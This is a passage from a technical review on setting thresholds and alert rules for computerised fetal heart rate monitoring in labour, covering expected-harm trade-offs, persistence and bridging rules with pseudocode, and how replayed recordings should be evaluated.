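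The economic results also give a rough value for a correct alert. Campbell and colleagues valued each additional year of life in full health at £25,000 and subtracted the extra costs to the health service. On that basis, the tool was worth £58 per labour if it prevented severe compromise in none of the 18 additional babies, and £183 if it prevented it in all of them. The difference of £125, multiplied by 22,833 labours and divided among 18 babies, is about £160,000 per baby. Raising specificity by a further percentage point, which would avoid 227 false alerts, was worth £20 per labour, or about £2,000 per false alert avoided.

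Preventing one case was therefore worth about 80 false alerts. If every correct alert prevented a case, the staff's operative births would just about break even. If only half did, a correct alert would be worth about 40 false ones, and it would be hard for even the simulated tool to break even. This estimate leaves out the value of preventing stillbirths among babies who are still severely compromised, the mother's health, and everything after the child turns 18. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions. The economic results are also very uncertain, as the 95% interval around the £58 runs from a loss of £171 to a gain of £288.

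The choice of which harms to count can change the result. When Campbell and colleagues included the cost of negligence claims, the tool's value fell from £58 to £51 per labour. In their main scenario, earlier delivery turned some stillbirths into live births of severely compromised babies, whose families might later claim compensation. A hospital that set its threshold only to reduce its own costs could therefore count saved lives against the system.

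A ward can compare two systems without first choosing a single value of *p*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend plotting net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences and looking for the system with the highest net benefit throughout that range. If the lines cross, people who weigh the harms differently may reasonably choose different systems.

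### Matching the caesarean rate

The Californian study *Accounting for Time From Labor Onset Improves the Detection of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* used current practice to limit false alarms, which avoided putting a value on harm. It used recordings from 37,522 deliveries, including 342 babies with HIE, and trained one classifier on 86 CTG features and another on the same features plus the time since labour began. It set each classifier's threshold so that the share of healthy babies flagged equalled the share born by emergency caesarean, 27.3%.

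| | Without time since labour began | With time since labour began |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy babies flagged | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| HIE detected by three hours before birth | 38.2% | 43.5% |
| HIE detected by one hour before birth | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Median time of detection before birth | 5.3 hours | 6.0 hours |

Staff had delivered 44.7% of the babies with HIE by emergency caesarean, so the classifier with time flagged 11 percentage points more of them at the same false-positive rate. Matching the false-positive rates allows a fair comparison of the two classifiers and gives a hospital a limit that staff already understand. An earlier version, described in *Prediction of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Using Events in Fetal Heart Rate* (Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also did better than staff by this standard. It flagged 61.8% of babies with HIE, compared with a caesarean rate of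 54.9%, while flagging 38.8% of healthy babies.

The match is much harder to defend, however, as a way to choose a threshold for a ward. It assumes that the current number of caesareans is acceptable, when one reason to improve monitoring is that many are unnecessary. At the Californian rate of 1.7 HIE cases per 1,000 births, the 2026 classifier would produce about 280 false alerts for every case it detected. The same calculation gives about 350 for caesareans, so the classifier improves on a very poor ratio. This count ignores the fact that some of the classifier's alerts would identify babies who had acidaemia without HIE.

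The benchmark also depends heavily on which women are included. In the 2023 study, which included only births where staff were worried enough to order a blood test, 38.9% of healthy babies were born by caesarean. The rate was 27.3% in the 2026 classifier study. In the larger cohort of 174,186 births that Vargas-Calixto and colleagues analysed the same year, 12.3% of all babies were born by caesarean. The same group of hospitals could therefore justify three very different thresholds. The caesarean rate is also a strange standard for an alert because, in the 2023 study, it was slightly higher for healthy babies than for babies with acidaemia but no HIE (38.9% versus 37.6%). Caesareans can prevent acidaemia, which may explain part of this difference.

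Staff perform many emergency caesareans for reasons unrelated to the fetal heart rate, such as stalled labour, so the match lets the classifier flag more healthy babies than staff deliver by caesarean because of a worrying recording. The match also leaves out forceps and vacuum births, which staff often use in response to a worrying recording late in labour. In an earlier Oxford study, staff carried out 3,068 operative births for suspected distress in babies who turned out to be well, and only 906 of these were caesareans.

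Even when the rates match, the number of caesareans would rise if staff kept performing all their usual ones and added some because of alerts, though they may decide not to operate after an alert. If the classifier flagged none of the healthy babies that staff already deliver by caesarean, more than half of all healthy babies would have an alert, a caesarean or both. The study does not report how many healthy babies had both.

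The next table shows how much the choice of method matters by applying each one to the four FHR-LINet settings, again assuming 5 cases per 1,000 labours.

| Method | Target | Setting chosen (false-positive rate) | False alerts accepted for one more detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | Highest value | 20% | 199 |
| Fixed false-positive rate | 15% | 15% | 87–117 |
| Match to Oxford operative births | At most 13% | 10% | 57–87 |
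| Match to Californian caesareans | 27.3% | Above 20% | More than 117 |
| Cap on alerts | One a day with 3,000 births a year | 10% | 57–87 |
| Expected harm | 80 false alerts per detection | 10% | 80 |

Three of the methods give the same setting here, but only because of the targets in this example. A unit with twice as many births and the same cap of one alert a day would have to use the 5% setting. Expected harm is the best starting point because it is the only method that targets the trade-off directly, although the figure of 80 is debatable.

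### Different thresholds for different actions

The threshold for calling a midwife to the room should be lower than the threshold for a caesarean. Wynants and colleagues explain that, in general, one model can have several thresholds because the harm of acting needlessly depends on the action. A calibrated risk of 1% might justify checking the recording and reducing oxytocin, but not operating.

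But gentler actions also do less good. Suppose one operative birth for a compromised baby justifies 40 needless ones, and that turning the woman onto her side does a tenth as much good and a hundredth as much harm (the last two figures are invented). Turning her when the baby is compromised would then justify 400 needless turns, which gives a threshold of 0.25%. That is below the average risk of 0.44% in the Oxford records, so staff might as well encourage every woman to lie on her side without waiting for an alert. However, alerts also interrupt staff and add to alarm fatigue, so very low thresholds are a bad idea even when the action itself is harmless.

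Using several thresholds also creates several kinds of alert. INFANT used three colours of alert, and 97% of women in the alert arm had at least one blue alert. Two levels, one for a prompt review and one for an urgent decision about delivery, would keep most of the advantage of several thresholds with fewer interruptions.

### Different thresholds for different risk groups

OxSys 1.5, the earlier Oxford prototype, used a lower threshold for women at higher risk. *Computerized data-driven interpretation of the intrapartum cardiotocogram*, by Georgieva, Redman and Papageorghiou, tested it on stored recordings of 22,790 labours. The OxSys score was mainly decelerative capacity, the average size of downward movements in the fetal heart rate over 15 minutes. Deep, steep or frequent decelerations increase it.

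The researchers began with one threshold of 5.8 beats per minute. They then lowered it to 4 for women with pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure) or thick meconium in the fluid, and raised it to 6.8 for everyone else. This improved sensitivity for severe compromise without increasing the false-positive rate. They also added a rule that triggered an alert if the first hour of the recording was flat and had no accelerations. An alert counted only if it came at least 15 minutes before birth.

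The comparison with clinical diagnosis again used operative births for suspected distress. Severe compromise meant death, brain injury, or at least 48 hours in intensive care after intubation or heart massage.

| Baby's condition | Number of babies | Flagged by staff | Flagged by OxSys 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe compromise | 187 | 71 (38.0%) | 81 (43.3%) |
| Cord pH below 7.05, without severe compromise | 613 | 190 (31.0%) | 221 (36.1%) |
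| Cord pH from 7.05 to below 7.15, without severe compromise | 3,197 | 719 (22.5%) | 789 (24.7%) |
| Cord pH 7.15 or above, without severe compromise | 18,793 | 3,068 (16.3%) | 2,710 (14.4%) |

The fall in false positives was unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten additional severe cases could have been (*p*-value 0.29). The difference in sensitivity is clearer when the first two groups are combined (37.8% for OxSys and 32.6% for staff). Georgieva and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same labours they used for this comparison, so OxSys would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They also left babies with a pH from 7.05 to below 7.15 out of the false-positive rate. Counting those babies as unaffected raises the rate to 15.9% for OxSys and 17.2% for staff.

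The lower threshold makes sense because decelerative capacity contains no information about pre-eclampsia or meconium. If a baby's risk is already higher, a smaller abnormality is enough to reach the same overall risk. Using two thresholds for decelerative capacity can therefore mean alerting at the same level of risk in both groups.

That argument no longer holds if the model already uses those risk factors and its scores are calibrated within each group. A risk of 1% then means the same with or without meconium, so lowering the threshold for one group would mean counting the meconium twice. It would also imply that missing a compromised baby was worse in that group. Smits finds this hard to justify in general, giving the example of a cancer doctor, who would hardly consider a missed lung cancer worse in one sex than the other. A group needs its own risk threshold only if acting on an alert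 has different consequences for that group, for instance because a previous operation makes a caesarean more dangerous.

### Different thresholds during labour

There is a similar case for changing the threshold during labour. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues found that some CTG features, such as the total time in decelerations, mean different things at different times. Mendis and colleagues found that longer windows needed lower thresholds to keep the false-positive rate the same, so they adjusted FHR-LINet's threshold every time its window grew.

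In the 2023 Californian study, the system had flagged 47.4% of babies with HIE and 26.9% of healthy babies by three hours before birth. By 40 minutes before birth, it had flagged another 14.4% of babies with HIE and 11.9% of healthy babies. For each percentage point of healthy babies flagged, the system flagged 1.8 points of babies with HIE in the first period but only 1.2 in the second. The later alerts were less accurate and left less time to act, which suggests that the threshold was too low near the end of labour or too high earlier.

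Including time as an input to the model is usually better than using several thresholds on the ward. The 2026 classifier included it, and its advantage was greatest three hours before birth. A threshold that changes when the cervix is fully open would depend on when someone last examined the woman, so an examination could make an alert appear or vanish even though nothing about the fetus had changed.

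Even with a perfectly calibrated score, one good reason to change the threshold during labour is that the available actions change. Once the baby's head is low enough, staff may be able to use forceps or a vacuum cup instead of performing a caesarean. If a needless delivery does less harm at that point, delivery becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk. Staff can make that judgement themselves if the screen shows the risk as well as the alert.

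### Different thresholds for poor signals

Keeping the Oxford neural network's false-positive rate constant required a higher threshold for poor-quality recordings. The higher threshold reduces needless alerts, but it makes compromised babies easier to miss because their recordings tend to have more missing signal.

Mendis and colleagues treated any window with too much missing signal as normal, whatever its score. At a false-positive rate of 15%, the growing-window method detected 56.5% of compromised babies when they accepted every window, but only 25.5% when they allowed no more than 10% of the signal to be missing. They trained a separate model for each limit, and stricter limits left less training data, which may explain part of the drop. OxSys used a looser rule and ignored windows in which less than half the signal was valid.

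It is better to calibrate the score for each level of signal quality and keep the same risk threshold. If the signal is too poor for a reliable score, the system should prompt staff to fix the sensor, because changing the threshold cannot recover the missing heart rate data.

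## Turning scores above the threshold into separate alerts

A fetus that is running short of oxygen usually receives several high scores, often with a lower one in between. If the software alerted staff to each high score, it could interrupt a midwife many times during one slow deterioration. It therefore needs rules for which high-risk epochs belong together, how many justify an alert, and when the episode has ended.

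These rules can shift an alert by two hours even if the model and the threshold stay the same. The example below uses invented scores for the first 200 minutes of a recording and a threshold of 0.60.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at (minutes) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Score | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
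| High-risk | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

If every crossing of the threshold starts a new alert, this labour has three alerts, at epoch 2, epochs 4 to 8, and epoch 10. But the two scores that separate them, 0.58 and 0.55, are just below the threshold, and most midwives would probably treat all three as a single episode.

### Building an alert segment

An alert segment is a run of high-risk epochs that the software treats as one alert. This pseudocode builds segments during labour, using only the scores available so far:

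```
ON = 0.60       threshold
MAX_GAP = 1     low or missing epochs allowed between high-risk ones
K, N = 3, 4     persistence rule: K high-risk epochs among the last N
QUIET = 60      minimum minutes between notices

each time an epoch ends:
    high = (a score exists) and (score > ON)            # mark

    if high:
        if there is no run: start a run with this epoch
        run.end = end of this epoch
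        gap = 0
    else if there is a run:
        gap = gap + 1                                   # bridge
        if gap > MAX_GAP:
            if run.is_segment: save it                  # close
            delete the run

    if there is a run and at least K of the
       last N epochs were high:                         # persist
        run.is_segment = true                           # open
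        if not run.notified and
           minutes since last notice >= QUIET:          # suppress repeats
            notify staff
            run.notified = true
```

In the example, the run starts with epoch 2 and continues through the single low scores in epochs 3 and 9. The persistence rule requires three high-risk epochs among the last four. This first happens at the end of epoch 5, so staff get one notice, at 100 minutes. The segment is still open at 200 minutes.

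Bridging is harder during labour than on a stored recording. When epoch 9 scores 0.55, nobody knows yet whether epoch 10 will be high again, so the software has to keep the segment open until a second low score arrives, then backdate the end to the last high-risk epoch. A segment can therefore stay open for 40 minutes after the episode has ended.

The start of a segment is also different from the time of its alert. This segment starts at 20 minutes, but staff are not alerted until 100 minutes. A study that measured warning time from the start of the segment would overstate it by 80 minutes.

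The order of the steps also affects when an alert occurs. In this code, a bridged epoch keeps the run going but does not count as high-risk. If it did count, a rule requiring five epochs in a row would alert at 120 minutes, after epochs 2 to 6, instead of at 160. Two hospitals could therefore report the same rule, bridging one-epoch gaps and requiring five epochs, but alert 40 minutes apart.

### Filtering out brief changes

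Several methods can stop brief changes in the score from producing separate alerts. Applied to the example, they give these results:

| Method | Segments | First alert (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain crossing of 0.60 | 3 | 40 |
| Bridge one-epoch gaps | 1 | 40 |
| Open above 0.60, close below 0.50 | 1 | 40 |
| Average of the last three scores above 0.60 | 1 | 80 |
| Three of the last four epochs high-risk | 1 | 100 |
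| Five high-risk epochs in a row | 1 | 160 |

With separate on and off thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, a segment opens when the score reaches the on threshold and closes only when it falls below a lower off threshold. This suits a score that hovers around the on threshold. The off threshold should be chosen carefully because, if it were 0.56 instead of 0.50, epoch 9 would close the segment and epoch 10 would open another.

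One-epoch bridging keeps a segment open however far the score falls during the gap, so a fall to 0.10 in epoch 3 would not end it. With an off threshold of 0.50, a score that settled at 0.52 for six hours would keep the segment open the whole time. A system can combine the two rules by bridging a gap only if the score stays above the off threshold.

A *k*-of-*n* rule alerts when at least *k* of the last *n* epochs are high-risk. Requiring five in a row is the special case where *k* and *n* are both five. This stricter rule restarts its count after a single low score, so it ignores epoch 2 in the example.

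Persistence rules remove fewer false alerts than they would if epochs were independent. Suppose that 10% of a healthy fetus's epochs are high-risk. If the epochs were independent, the chance that five given consecutive epochs would all be high-risk would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the cause of a high score, such as pressure on the cord or a sleeping fetus, often lasts longer than one 20-minute epoch. If 70% of high-risk epochs are followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or about 1 in 42. A lasting error can satisfy any persistence rule. If the monitor follows the mother's pulse for two hours and the model gives that signal a high score, all six epochs will be high-risk.

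Smoothing replaces each score with an average of recent ones. Unlike a *k*-of-*n* rule, it depends on how high the scores are. Scores of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.85 average 0.62, so one very high score can trigger an alert that a 3-of-4 rule would prevent. This is useful if the high score is real, but not if it comes from a slipped sensor. The average must use only past scores.

A hospital has to choose the threshold and the method together. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.55 would make the five-in-a-row rule alert at 120 minutes instead of 160, because epoch 3 would then count. A strict persistence rule with a low threshold can therefore alert as early as a looser rule with a high threshold, so a fair comparison sets every method to the same false-positive rate per labour. No published labour study appears to have compared all these methods this way.

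### Suppressing repeats

Once staff know about an episode, further alerts about it add to their workload without telling them much. In INFANT's alert arm, women who had any alerts had a median of nine per labour. A common remedy is a quiet period after each alert. NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour* recommends a full assessment at least every hour, so 60 minutes is a reasonable starting point for its length.

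A quiet period is a poor substitute for bridging. In the example, plain crossing produces notices at 40, 80 and 200 minutes. A 60-minute quiet period would delay the second notice until 100 minutes, but there would still be three notices.

Discarding the delayed notice would be worse. Staff would hear about the single high score at 40 minutes, then nothing about epochs 4 to 8, which are the most worrying part of the recording. The pseudocode avoids this by holding the notice and sending it once the quiet period ends, if the persistence rule is still satisfied.

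Suppression should also stop when the situation becomes more serious. If a ward uses two alert levels, a lower-level alert should never suppress a higher-level one. A notice about signal loss also should not delay an alert about the fetus.

### Missing epochs

Signal loss can delay an alert or prevent it. If epoch 5 in the example had no score, a rule that requires five epochs in a row above the threshold, and treats a gap as breaking the run, would not alert during these 200 minutes. The 3-of-4 rule in the pseudocode would alert at 140 minutes instead of 100.

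Vargas-Calixto and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their 2023 Californian study. It allowed up to half the epochs to be missing and made no decision if more were. Their companion study, *Accounting for Nulliparity in the Prediction of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Using Cardiotocography* (Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues, 2023), required scores for at least three epochs in a window of five, and every available score had to be high. If epoch 5 were missing, this rule would still alert at 160 minutes, as it would with a complete recording.

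The drawback is that "five in a row" can mean three high scores and two blanks, which is weaker evidence than five high scores. Allowing blanks is probably still the better choice in labour, where signal loss is most common shortly before birth. Treating a missing epoch as low would make the system least likely to alert when staff have the least information. Repeating the last score would also be risky, because a high score from an hour ago could keep an alert going, and a low one could hide a deterioration.

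The pseudocode closes a segment after either two low scores or two missing ones. A working system would also need to record which occurred, because two low scores suggest that the fetus has recovered, while two missing scores suggest only that the sensor needs attention.

### How many epochs to require

The 2023 Californian study tests this question most directly. It used 40,976 births in which the baby had a blood test within two hours. Of these babies, 37,546 were healthy, 3,056 had acidosis without HIE and 374 had HIE.

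For each 20-minute epoch, the researchers calculated 11 features. Six counted the transitions between baseline, accelerations and decelerations, and the other five measured the time spent in each kind of heart-rate or contraction event. A random forest of 2,500 decision trees converted the features into a score. The system recommended intervention if the last *n* epochs were all high-risk, subject to the allowance for missing ones.

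The researchers varied the threshold for every value of *n* from 1 to 10, and the AUC was highest when *n* was 5. They then set the threshold so that the system flagged no more healthy babies than staff had delivered by caesarean. They repeated the whole process 100 times, training on a random 90% of the births and testing on the other 10%. The table gives the median results for epochs starting 3 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour before birth. Each epoch's score would have been available 20 minutes after the epoch started.

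| | Healthy | Acidosis without HIE | HIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by 3 hours before birth | 26.9% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| Flagged by 40 minutes before birth | 38.8% | 48.3% | 61.8% |
| Born by caesarean | 38.9% | 37.6% | 54.9% |

The system's detection rate first exceeded the caesarean rate 2 hours 40 minutes before birth in the acidosis group and 1 hour 40 minutes before birth in the HIE group. The system had flagged about three-quarters of the HIE cases it detected by three hours before birth, when staff would still have had time to act.

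Those detections came with many false alerts. Applied to the whole cohort, the later rates mean about 14,570 healthy babies flagged and 231 with HIE, or 63 healthy babies for every HIE case. If alerts for babies with acidosis also count as correct, the ratio falls to about nine healthy babies per affected baby. On an ordinary ward, the ratio for HIE would probably be worse, because HIE was about five times as common among these blood-tested babies as in the group's larger cohort. But babies whose recordings never worried staff enough to order a test would probably set off fewer alerts.

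The reported 95% interval for HIE detection, 60.4% to 63.3%, understates the uncertainty because it describes how much the median varied across 100 splits of the same births. An ordinary interval for a proportion based on 374 babies would be about 57% to 67%.

The result also does not show that five epochs is the best number for a ward. An alert 40 minutes before birth counts as much in the AUC as one six hours before. A rule requiring three epochs might separate the groups slightly less well but help more babies by alerting sooner. The best number could also depend on the model, because a noisier score needs more confirmation.

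Five epochs take 100 minutes to record, so the system cannot recommend anything before then. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues considered this acceptable because most of the women had recordings lasting 12 hours or more. It is still slow by clinical standards, since the longest duration in NICE's criteria is 50 minutes, after which low variability becomes a red feature. For patterns that the guideline covers, a midwife who follows it should have called an obstetrician well before the software alerts. The software could still help if staff had missed the pattern, or if the model had detected something that the guideline leaves out.

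Long labours, by contrast, give the rule more chances to raise a false alert. The 2023 study used at most the last 12 hours of each recording, or 36 epochs, which contain 32 possible runs of five consecutive epochs. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues tested their 2026 classifier on whole labours of up to 72 hours, which can contain 212 such runs.

In the companion study, a single classifier and threshold flagged 46.8% of healthy babies whose mothers had not given birth before, compared with 28.2% of other healthy babies. First labours are usually longer, which may partly explain the difference. HIE was also 1.43 times as common among babies of first-time mothers, so some of the difference may have been justified. Adding an input for whether the mother had given birth before did not improve detection across the two groups. A hospital should therefore check its false-positive rate separately for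 short and long labours.

### Recordings that are too short for the rule

A persistence rule cannot trigger an alert if the recording ends before the rule can be satisfied. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how serious this limitation can be in a different emergency in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*. They looked for signs of stroke in the pulse signal from a finger sensor, and their system raised an alert after five high-risk windows in a row, with no gaps.

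The rule appeared to work well on high-risk patients without a stroke. At the longest prediction setting, 29% of their windows in intensive care were high-risk, but only 17% of patients had an alert. In the emergency department, 14% of windows were high-risk and 2% of patients had an alert. Percentages of windows and patients aren't directly comparable, but these show that isolated high scores were far more common than sustained ones.

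Among patients who had a stroke, the same rule raised an alert for 168 of 174 in intensive care but only 46 of 112 in the emergency department. This was mostly because recordings were shorter in the emergency department, with a median of 26 minutes compared with 7.4 hours in intensive care. Of the 112 emergency department patients, 62 had fewer than five windows, too few to trigger an alert at any score. Of the 50 with enough windows, 46 (92%) had an alert.

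Short recordings also help to explain the 2% false-alert rate, because the system could not raise a false alarm for patients who were monitored too briefly to trigger an alert. Ding and colleagues rightly included these patients when they calculated the detection rate. Leaving them out would have raised it from 41% to 92%. The study is better evidence about persistence rules than about predicting stroke, because the model discriminated poorly when no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

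The labour equivalent is a woman who arrives shortly before birth, or whose midwife starts CTG only after hearing something worrying. Under a five-epoch rule, the system could not alert during her first 100 minutes of CTG. One solution is to use a shorter rule with a higher threshold, such as two epochs above 0.70, until five epochs are available. With any rule, the screen should show when the system cannot alert yet.

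The same limit prevents researchers from testing the Californian rule on the most widely available labour dataset. Its 552 public Czech recordings begin no more than 90 minutes before birth and last 74 minutes on average, so none could contain five 20-minute epochs.

### Sudden events need a separate rule

Some emergencies leave no time for a persistence rule. In cord prolapse, the umbilical cord slips down ahead of the baby and the baby's body presses on it. In placental abruption, the placenta comes away from the wall of the uterus before birth. In uterine rupture, the uterus tears, most often along the scar of an earlier caesarean. NICE tells staff to rule out all three when a recording is pathological. A single deceleration lasting three minutes or more makes a recording pathological.

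Suppose the heart rate collapses halfway through an epoch and stays low. The score arrives ten minutes later, past NICE's nine-minute limit. A rule that requires five consecutive scores above the threshold would alert after 90 minutes at the earliest. If the sensor also loses more than four minutes of signal, the Californian system gives no score.

The solution is a second rule based directly on the heart rate rather than the risk score. It could alert whenever the rate has been more than 15 beats per minute below its baseline for three minutes, which matches NICE's definition of a prolonged deceleration. Unlike the fixed limits on existing monitors, this rule would catch a lasting fall from 150 to 120. Quiet periods and persistence rules should not apply to this alert. A sudden fall sometimes means the sensor has switched to the mother's pulse, and staff need to check for that immediately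 too.

Shorter windows can reduce the delay for problems that develop over 10 or 20 minutes. *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate* describes software that updates its reading of the CTG every minute, using the last ten minutes of signal. It identifies features such as decelerations and does not produce a risk score, but a risk model could use the same timing. Five consecutive readings would cover only 14 minutes of recording, but because they overlap, they would provide much weaker confirmation than five separate epochs. A persistence rule should therefore specify both the number of scores it needs and the minutes of recording they cover.

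Speed matters most while the woman is pushing, because NICE warns that oxygen shortage is more common and develops faster then. At this stage, NICE classes a rise of 20 beats per minute in the baseline heart rate as a red feature instead of an amber one. A ward could likewise require fewer epochs above the threshold before alerting once pushing begins, but it would have to accept more false alerts or raise the threshold.

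A system can also let very high scores skip the persistence rule. *Heart Failure Alert Duration and Time at Risk of Heart Failure* tested this in remotely monitored patients with heart failure. High-risk alerts counted immediately, but moderate ones counted only if they lasted more than 15 days. False alerts fell from 136 to 84, but missed cases rose from one to four and sensitivity fell from 96% to 87%. Such a rule can therefore still miss cases whose scores never rise above moderate. Labour would need a much shorter wait, but the same trade-off would apply.

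### Summarising a segment

Once the software has built a segment, it can describe it with a few numbers. The area above the threshold combines how high the scores were with how long they stayed there:

area above threshold = epoch length × sum of (score − threshold) over the high-risk epochs

The table compares the three segments from plain crossing with the single segment that results from bridging.

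| Summary | Epoch 2 | Epochs 4–8 | Epoch 10 | Bridged segment (epochs 2–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (minutes) | 20 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| Duration (minutes) | 20 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Peak score | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Mean score | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Area above threshold (score × minutes) | 0.6 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

The alert formed by bridging the three segments has the same peak as the longest segment and only a slightly larger area, but it lasts nearly twice as long and has a lower mean. Durations and means from two hospitals are therefore comparable only if both hospitals use the same bridging rule.

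To judge urgency, staff need both the peak and the latest score, because a peak of 0.77 is more urgent if the score is still rising than if it has since fallen to 0.61. However, one bad epoch can leave the peak falsely high for the rest of the segment. The mean is the least useful at the bedside because hours of mildly raised scores can hide a sharp rise at the end.

The area is a better basis for ranking several women by how much attention they need, though it gives only a ranking, not a probability. If one woman has had three epochs at 0.90 and another has had ten at 0.65, the areas are 18 and 10, which puts the first woman ahead. Duration alone would put the second ahead. But the area never falls while a segment is open, so a woman whose baby is recovering could stay near the top of the list. Ranking by the area over the last hour or two would avoid that.

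The most important details for later audit are the segment's start, end and duration, the time of the notice and the reason the segment closed. A hospital can use these to work out when the scores first rose, how long the persistence rule delayed the alert and what staff did next. It should also keep the individual scores so that it can test other rules on the same labours.

Labour studies rarely report their alerts as segments, but Fridman and Ben Shachar (2026) do in *A Foundation Model Approach for Fetal Stress Prediction During Labor*. They trained a model on the Czech recordings to predict a cord pH below 7.15. The model scores overlapping 7.5-minute windows, and each unbroken run of scores above 0.5 becomes an alert segment. They describe each segment by its length, its highest score and the cumulative sum of its scores.

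For the two women above, the cumulative sum would be 2.7 and 6.5, so unlike the area above the threshold, it would put the woman with the long, mild episode first. It also grows with the number of windows per hour, so it would double if the software produced scores twice as often.

Fridman and Ben Shachar's model had an AUC of 0.83, but the test set contained only 55 recordings, 11 of them from babies with a pH below 7.15. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.99 for the AUC. The test set is far too small to show which summary best predicts the outcome.

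They also report that most false alerts coincided with patterns that clinicians found worrying on later review. This is weak reassurance, because experts had already classified about 70% of the Czech recordings as suspicious or pathological, so even randomly placed alerts would often have fallen on one of those recordings.

A study that compares summaries should use the values available to staff when the alert appeared. In the worked example, the area is 4.0 when the 3-of-4 rule alerts at 100 minutes and doesn't reach 12.8 until 200 minutes. A summary of the finished segment would look more informative than the values staff could have seen in time to act.

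## Measuring missed cases, warning time and false alarms

A hospital can estimate how a threshold and an alert rule would perform by running the complete system on recordings of past labours. The results for the same system can vary widely depending on which labours the hospital includes and what it counts as one case.

### Replaying recorded labours as if live

A replay feeds each recording to the system in the order in which the monitor produced it:

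1. Fix the model, the signal cleaning, the threshold and the alert rule, using labours that will play no part in the test.
2. Take every later labour in which staff used CTG, including short labours, caesareans and recordings with poor signal.
3. Release one epoch at a time, and time each alert from the end of the last epoch it needs.
4. Save every score, alert and missing score before looking up how the babies were.

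Testing a model on labours that took place after its training comes closest to real use, because staff, equipment and patients change after the developers finish. *Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms* reports that CTG-net, a neural network trained at Keio University Hospital in Japan, had an AUC of 0.71 on 380 later deliveries.

Tests on recorded labours can easily use information that a live system would not yet have. Fridman and Ben Shachar score each recording in sliding windows, which would work live, but then classify the labour by the largest alert segment in the whole recording. Nobody can know which segment is largest until labour ends. A live version would have to assess segments while they were still growing, and would probably need a different threshold.

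It is also unclear which recordings they tested. They set aside 55 for the test, 11 of them from acidaemic babies, but they report results for 12 acidaemic babies and an accuracy of 78.6%. That accuracy equals 44 correct out of 56, and no whole number out of 55 gives the same percentage. The 56 recordings they used to decide when to stop training included 12 acidaemic babies. If the results come from those recordings, they are probably somewhat too good.

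Published tests also tend to leave out difficult labours. According to *Investigating pH based evaluation of fetal heart rate (FHR) recordings*, the 552 public Czech recordings were selected from 9,164, excluding labours with a second stage longer than 30 minutes and recordings with half or more of the signal missing in any 30-minute window. The Czech collection is still the only public one suitable for a replay. *Computerised Cardiotocography Analysis for the Automated Detection of Fetal Compromise during Labour* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2023) lists just one other, which contains calculated features instead of the signals.

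Large private collections have gaps too. In their 2026 study of time measures, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues analysed 174,186 of 297,280 births. They left out some babies who died or had seizures or encephalopathy but had no blood test, because nobody could confirm that these babies had been short of oxygen. Staff at these hospitals ordered the test only when they suspected a problem, so some of the missing babies may be ones whose recordings had not worried staff, and those are the cases a new system most needs to find. Lovers, Daumer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, add that hospitals may withhold recordings from births that could lead to a lawsuit.

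### Epochs, alert segments and labours

In an invented example, a replay covers 1,000 ten-hour labours, 10 of which end in fetal compromise. The system marks 600 of the 30,000 epochs as high-risk, and these form 200 alert segments in 110 labours.

| Unit | From compromised labours | From healthy labours | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk epochs | 60 of 300 | 540 of 29,700 | 20% | 1.8% | 10% |
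| Alert segments | 10 | 190 | – | – | 5% |
| Labours with an alert | 6 of 10 | 104 of 990 | 60% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

Sensitivity is lowest for epochs, partly because many of the 300 epochs came before anything was wrong. Positive predictive value is highest for epochs because the segments in compromised labours lasted longer, so each one contributed more epochs. Segments have no false-positive rate because there is no natural way to count the alerts that could have occurred but did not. A paper that reported the 60% from labours together with the 1.8% from epochs would make the system look far better than it is.

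Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading when most babies are healthy. Fridman and Ben Shachar report it for all their test recordings and for five subgroups, and in all six groups it equals the share of healthy babies, which is what a system that never alerted would score. A system that does alert can get this score only if its correct alerts and false alarms are equal in number. Only one healthy recording had a final probability above 0.5, so if that was the cut-off, the system detected one of the 12 acidaemic babies. Its AUC was still 0.83, because a model can rank recordings well even if its threshold is poorly chosen.

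Some studies' findings can't be converted into results per labour. Park and colleagues used 519,800 minutes of recording from 22,522 deliveries, an average of only 23 minutes each. They could measure how well their model classified five-minute segments, but not how many women would have had an alert by the end of labour. Breda and colleagues tested a network on 50 recordings of the last half-hour before vaginal births, with equal numbers of affected and unaffected babies. Their results can't be used to estimate how often false alarms would occur on a ward, where affected babies are a small minority and labour lasts for hours.

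A useful report gives these figures for the same system at the same threshold: the number of compromised babies detected and missed, the share of healthy labours with at least one alert, false alerts per monitored hour, the positive predictive value and the spread of lead times. It should also give the share of monitored time without a score, since a system that often produces no score will raise few false alerts.

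### Repeated looks at the same fetus

Every new score is another chance for a false alert. If each healthy epoch has a probability *q* of triggering one, and the epochs are independent, then over *m* epochs:

chance of at least one false alert = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

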